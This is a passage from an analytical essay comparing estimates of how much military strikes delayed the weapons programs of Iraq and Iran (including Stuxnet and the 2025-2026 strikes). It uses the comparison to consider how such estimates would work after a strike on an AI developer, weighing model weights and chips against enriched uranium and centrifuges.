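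Much of the difference came from what Iraq had moved. The inspectors' departure gave it about 18 hours' warning, and according to the report, workers had probably removed much of the critical equipment. After five cruise missiles struck one research center, officials there reported only minor damage. Iraq kept essential missile documents with a security agency or in people's homes, and most of the engineers had probably survived. The strikes destroyed a test stand that Iraq needed for its engines, but the analysts estimated that a new one would take only several months. Moving the machines might have broken some of them, but the analysts called this damage "impossible to quantify without on-site inspections".

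Later evidence broadly supports the missile estimate. American officials said in mid-2000 that Iraq was flight-testing the missile again, and Iraq later built a longer-range version. This fits a delay of one to two years, possibly less, but nobody knows when the tests would have resumed without the bombing.

The same report was badly wrong about other weapons, stating that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological agents. It also stated that Iraq's nuclear scientists could begin rebuilding if inspectors stayed away. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Having underestimated what Iraq had in 1991, the Americans overestimated it after 1998.

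The loss of the inspectors helps explain the second error. Iraq was largely uninspected from 1998 to 2002, which left the state of its weapons programs uncertain, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The operation did limited damage and coincided with the loss of inspections, the best means of assessing that damage. Without inspections, an attacker may wrongly believe that the target is recovering. In Iraq's case, fear of hidden weapons became a main argument for the invasion.

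### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges fail at Natanz, then Iran's main enrichment plant. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, suggested that Stuxnet was responsible, although centrifuges of this type often broke even without sabotage.

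Abecassis of MIRI gives 11 percent as the share of centrifuges affected by the Stuxnet worm, which is about right. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted roughly 8,700 installed machines in November 2009, so 1,000 broken machines would be between 11 and 12 percent. But fewer than 5,000 machines were enriching uranium at any time that year. If all the broken machines were in use, the worm disabled at least a fifth of the plant's working capacity.

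Officials estimated a much longer delay than one might expect from these counts. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that failures had set Iran back several years and that it could not have a bomb before 2015. The New York Times later reported that the Obama administration had internally estimated the delay from the sabotage at 18 months to two years.

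However, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from about 1.8 tonnes to about 3.2 tonnes in the year after October 2009, according to the IAEA. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka used the inspectors' data to argue that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet was circumstantial and inconclusive. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran on balance, partly by making it more careful about protecting its plants.

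Barzashka's evidence is strong enough to counter any claim that Stuxnet stopped enrichment, but it can't rule out a delay. Iran might have produced even more without the worm, and it could have used the parts for 1,000 replacement centrifuges to build additional ones. Still, anyone who estimates a two-year delay should explain why production kept rising, and the public claims included no explanation. Outsiders can raise this objection only because inspectors remained at Natanz throughout and reported the plant's output every few months.

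### Where the errors were, and how typical they are

The American accounts of damage to known buildings were mostly accurate. The large errors were about sites and stocks that analysts couldn't see, and about what the victim would do next. An AI developer could resemble Iraq in both respects. It might have rented clusters that the attacker didn't know about, and a government might decide to support it after the strike.

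Four cases are too few to calculate an error rate, and three of them come from one country under one ruler. The sample is also limited to cases where a lot of evidence came out later, usually because the targeted country lost a war or had inspectors on its territory. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are too recent for estimates to be checked against later evidence.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. They found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the critical sites were. The attacks that caused delays came well before a bomb was imminent, when the attacker had the weakest legal case for striking.

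Israel's 2007 destruction of a Syrian reactor is the best counterexample to the view that such strikes always backfire. Israel kept quiet about the strike, and INSS credits this silence with letting President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. But civil war broke out four years after the strike, and Islamic State fighters later held the site, so even here nobody can say how much of the delay came from the bombing.

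## The conflicting estimates after the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. By July 2, officials had variously estimated the delay to Iran's program at a few months, one to two years, and many years. Inspectors have still not seen the bombed sites, so nobody can check these estimates as inspectors did in Iraq after 1991. But the case shows how officials form estimates when the evidence is fresh and incomplete, as it would be just after a strike on an AI data center.

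### The first ten days

The earliest estimate came from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose analysts had information from little more than 24 hours after the American attack. Using a preliminary damage assessment by US Central Command, they concluded that Iran could restart key equipment, including centrifuges, within months, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear* (2025). They also thought Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the attack. They judged that the bombs had collapsed the entrance to Fordow, the most deeply buried plant, but had not destroyed its underground infrastructure, according to PBS's *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back*, an Associated Press report.

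The DIA put the overall delay at months, with "low confidence". According to *CIA backs Trump's claim of severe damage to Iran's nuclear infrastructure*, a New York Times article carried by the Deccan Herald, the estimate depended heavily on the analysts' assumption that Fordow was moderately damaged. In that case, the plant would be inoperable and Iran would not try to rebuild its enrichment there. If the analysts were wrong, Iran could build a quick version of a nuclear weapon within months.

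News organizations published the DIA's leaked findings on June 24. CNN's first story didn't mention that the agency had low confidence in them, according to the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Former intelligence officers told the site that the DIA had probably relied on American intercepts of conversations among deceitful Iranian sources. That is a reasonable worry, but a day after the attack the analysts probably had little other evidence besides satellite pictures, which can't show much of a plant inside a mountain.

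On June 25 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced new intelligence from a source he described as historically reliable. He said in the CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) that several key facilities "would have to be rebuilt over the course of years". Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, also said that rebuilding the three sites would take years. According to the New York Times article, the new intelligence covered only the sites the Americans had hit and did not address whether Iran could continue its nuclear work at secret ones.

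The Israel Atomic Energy Commission went further that day, saying the attacks had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons "by many years", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The commission added that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. That was a large condition, because nobody outside Iran knew where the material was.

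Rafael Grossi heads the IAEA, whose inspectors monitored the plants until the bombing. He thought vibration had wrecked the delicate centrifuges at Fordow, but on June 29 he told CBS that Iran could be enriching uranium again in a "matter of months". Both could be true, because Iran could install other centrifuges elsewhere.

On July 2 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, estimated the delay at one to two years, "probably closer to two years". He offered no evidence, according to The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025).

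### What each estimate timed

| Who | Date in 2025 | Estimate | What it timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | June 22–23 | Months | The program overall |
| CIA director | June 25 | Years | Rebuilding several facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25 | Many years | The ability to build weapons |
| IAEA director general | June 29 | Months | Renewed enrichment |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2 | One to two years | "Their program" |

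Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates were for different things. Iran might leave Fordow in ruins for a decade, start a few centrifuges elsewhere within three months and have a bomb within a year. In that case, Ratcliffe would have been right about how long the damaged facilities would be out of use, and Grossi about how soon enrichment could resume, but neither had estimated how long the strikes would delay a weapon.

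The Pentagon's figure is the hardest to interpret, because Parnell did not define the program he said was delayed. Al-Monitor (2025) took him to mean that the strikes had set back uranium enrichment by close to two years. Flaherty and Luna (2025), in *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*, took him to mean that Iran was now close to two years from being able to build a weapon. If a weapon had been three to six months away before the strikes, a two-year setback would put it 27 to 30 months away, but if it was two years away after the strikes, they had added only 18 to 21 months.

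Parnell also said that the attack had degraded Iran's capability and "perhaps even their ambition to build a bomb", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*. A government that loses interest could delay its program forever, but analysts can't estimate this from the physical damage.

One disagreement remains, because the Israeli commission and American intelligence agencies gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon.

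### The later American estimate

In May 2026, Reuters reported that before the June 2025 attacks, American agencies thought Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the attacks, once the agencies had more time to assess them, they thought Iran would need about nine months to a year (Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, 2026).

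This estimate is much more useful than the first public claims because it gives the expected time both with and without the strikes. Subtracting one range from the other gives a setback of three to nine months, or six months between the midpoints. The DIA's "months" is therefore closer to the later estimate than the Pentagon's one to two years, even though the DIA had less evidence and openly doubted its own answer.

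That agreement does not prove the DIA right, because the later figure also came from American intelligence and the agencies were still working without inspectors. Reuters' sources described a broad consensus among the agencies but said outlying assessments occur.

The estimate stayed at up to a year from the summer of 2025 until May 2026, although more than ten months had passed, because it counts from a decision to build a weapon. If Iran had started work on a bomb right after the attacks, it would have been nearly finished by then. American intelligence and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped working on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly preserved key parts of that work. The attacks may therefore have lengthened a project that Iran had not begun. A strike on an AI developer in the middle of a training run would interrupt work already under way, so it would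 delay the developer in calendar time.

### The uranium nobody can locate

Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium accounts for much of the remaining uncertainty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. With further enrichment, that is enough for about ten bombs.

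Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent pure, and uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach that level, by the standard formula for enrichment effort. Most of the work comes at the beginning, when nearly all the unwanted atoms are still in the mixture. Destroying most of a country's centrifuges therefore delays a weapon much less if the 60 percent uranium survives, because a fairly small number of machines could finish enriching it.

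Before the attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and only estimated the other 8, less than a fifth of a bomb's worth. The bombing left the IAEA unable, as of June 2026, to give any information about the size, composition or whereabouts of the whole stock, which had been enough for ten bombs.

The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that 265 to 287 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Reuters reports that the IAEA believes about half of the stockpile, roughly 220 kilograms, was in the Isfahan tunnels. The two estimates for Isfahan differ by 45 to 67 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb.

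Satellites can photograph the tunnel entrances but not the uranium inside. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which workers could move without large vehicles. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance at Isfahan and asked to inspect, but Iran refused. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also mentions activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose the agency could not confirm. A satellite photograph in Murphy's *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. Iran might have been repairing the building, protecting it from the weather or covering whatever was inside.

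### Other reasons the estimates differ

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, made the best official argument for a long delay. He pointed to a plant at Isfahan that converted uranium gas into solid forms and eventually into metal for a bomb. He argued that without it, Iran could not make a weapon, however much gas it had saved. Inspectors and independent experts agreed that the damage had created a serious bottleneck and that rebuilding the plant would probably take years.

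That argument depends on Iran having no secret second conversion plant. The later intelligence estimate of nine months to a year implies that American analysts expected Iran to get around the bottleneck somehow. Otherwise, their estimate would also have been in years.

Expertise is even harder to measure. Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He accepted that bombs can't erase knowledge, but said that know-how "certainly can be destroyed". Even with a documented design, a team that has never assembled the device may need several attempts. Iran's delay could therefore be longer than the intelligence agencies think.

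The agencies also lack a full count of the surviving centrifuges. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, four years before the bombing. It also has not visited a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The common statement that the attackers destroyed or badly damaged three plants covers only the plants known to be operating.

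Before the war, the IAEA aimed to detect within a month if a country had diverted one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. It has gone without access to Iran's stock for more than 17 months. Grossi says the agency has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors connect what they see on one visit with what they measured on the last. Even if Iran let inspectors back tomorrow, they would need to reconstruct what had happened since their last visit.

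Iran says the attacks made normal inspections impossible. In November 2026 it argued that it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Western governments call this stonewalling. Iran may well have other reasons to keep inspectors out, but the stated one makes sense, because an accurate damage report would also show which targets had survived. An AI developer that feared a second strike would have the same reason to refuse inspections.

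### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, partly to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. Two months later, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not changed. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, though Israel had hit some nuclear ones, including a uranium-processing facility in late March. Satellite images also showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab.

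The American estimate was that the additional damage caused no additional setback. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the program, told Reuters that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Destroying more buildings could add little delay while the uranium survived and Iran had another way to process it. American officials considered ground raids to retrieve the uranium from Isfahan.

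By August, officials and nuclear experts were saying that the attacks had significantly slowed the program without ending it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought the capability was "largely still there". In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai also described the delay as significant but warned that Isfahan remained a major threat, according to Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* (2026). None of them put a new number of months on the delay. The latest public American estimate appears to be the nine months to a year that Reuters reported in May.

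The return to war contradicts any claim that the first attacks had solved the problem permanently, but it does not prove that the first assessments were wrong. The first attacks might have failed, or they might have worked and Iran might have begun to rebuild. The attacker might also have had other reasons to strike again, and in this case the aims included much besides the nuclear program.

The timing of the second war doesn't show which estimate was right either. The war began about eight months after the first American strikes, sooner than even the low end of the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years. That would count against the estimate if Iran's recovery had caused the war. But the targets were mostly conventional, which suggests that recovered nuclear plants were not the immediate reason. Some analysts thought the June attacks had left few major nuclear targets that were easy and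 safe to destroy, which fits the official view that the known plants were badly damaged.

Threats are even weaker evidence. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain. He may have new intelligence about it or want leverage in negotiations.

### Political pressure on the public claims

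While the bomber crews were still flying home, Trump announced that the strikes had "totally obliterated" the Iranian sites. No analyst could have known yet whether this was true. From then on, anyone in the government who gave a cautious estimate was contradicting the president.

When the DIA's findings leaked, the White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". OPB (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the FBI was investigating the leak, and according to Fortune, Rubio called the people responsible "professional stabbers". Trump's lawyer threatened to sue The New York Times for libel. In August 2025, Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon did not name the report as the reason, but analysts preparing the next assessment almost certainly realized that it might have been.

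The administration also influenced who explained the evidence. It chose Hegseth and Rubio to brief the Senate in place of intelligence officials, and added Ratcliffe after senators objected privately. The White House's *Experts Agree* (2025) collected supportive quotations and claimed that every knowledgeable person thought the facilities had been obliterated. The quotations from Grossi and Ratcliffe describe very serious damage, but Grossi was speaking of the centrifuges, and a few days later he estimated that enrichment could resume within months.

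Pressure also came from outside the White House. Israel's prime minister had presented the program as a threat to his country's existence, so he had reason to announce a decisive success. The people who leaked the DIA's report may have wanted to embarrass Trump. Reporters who repeated the report's estimate of "months" without mentioning that it was made with "low confidence" made the evidence look firmer than it was.

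The confidential estimates seem to have changed less than the public claims. In the spring of 2026, the agencies still estimated that Iran was at most a year from a weapon, while a White House spokeswoman repeated that the first operation had "obliterated" its facilities. This suggests that analysts had not simply adjusted their figures to suit the president, though an outsider can't know what they would have written without the pressure.

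An official statement is therefore most useful when it names a milestone and estimates how long the program needed to reach it before the attack and how long it needs afterward. Calling a building "destroyed" can be accurate and still mislead people about the program. After a strike on an AI developer, politicians would also be tempted to describe the damage to the building rather than the delay to the program.

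### How far the comparison with AI holds

Highly enriched uranium and model weights both preserve earlier work, so an owner who still has either one after losing the machines that produced it can avoid repeating most of that work. The comparison is closest for a checkpoint saved late in a training run, when most of the computation for the final model may already be done, just as most of the enrichment work on Iran's uranium has been.

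However, unlike uranium, model weights can be copied. An inspector who finds all 440.9 kilograms of uranium at Isfahan knows that none of it is at Fordow, but finding one copy of a model doesn't show how many others exist. A developer can also routinely keep copies in another city, while Iran had to move its only stock before the strikes. Weights are therefore more likely than uranium to survive a strike, and their destruction is much harder to verify.

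Like centrifuges, AI chips are numerous, expensive and useless without a working building around them. But AI chips have an enormous civilian market, so a developer that loses some can rent others or take them from its own commercial work, while Iran cannot rent centrifuges. Iran does make its own centrifuges, however, and very few countries can make advanced AI chips. A blockade of chips might therefore hurt an AI program more than a blockade of centrifuges would hurt Iran's enrichment, at least once the program had put the chips already in the country to use.

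Centrifuges and accelerators also differ in how many a hidden site would need. Iran's uranium is already close to weapons grade, so a small plant would be enough to finish enriching it. A large training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, plus the power and cooling for them, so a replacement site would be much harder to hide. Running a trained model takes far fewer accelerators.

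Albright's point about know-how applies less to AI researchers. Iran's weapon expertise belonged to a small group working in secret on a device it had never tested. AI researchers are more numerous, many publish their work or move between companies, and they test their methods every day. Some skills are still scarce, especially in running the largest clusters, and losing the people who have them could delay a developer for months. But if the developer's models can already do part of the research, some of the know-how is in the weights, which the developer can copy.

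An AI estimate goes out of date faster because computing capacity is growing. The estimate for Iran did not change in the ten and a half months between the American strikes and Reuters' report. Over the same period, worldwide AI computing capacity would nearly triple if it doubled every seven months, its current rate. A struck developer might not share in all of that growth, but an analyst would still need to update an estimate made at the start of the period.

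Inspectors had access to Iran's declared plants until the bombing started, and they could say to within a few kilograms how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. No comparable body has standing access to AI data centers, so an attacker would have a poorer baseline than the United States and Israel had in June 2025. The milestone used to measure delay would also be vaguer, because people agree on what a nuclear weapon is but dispute what level of AI ability is dangerous.

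AI development is easier to follow in one respect. Iran could enrich uranium for years without showing anyone the product, but a commercial developer has to release models to earn money from them, and outsiders can test each one.
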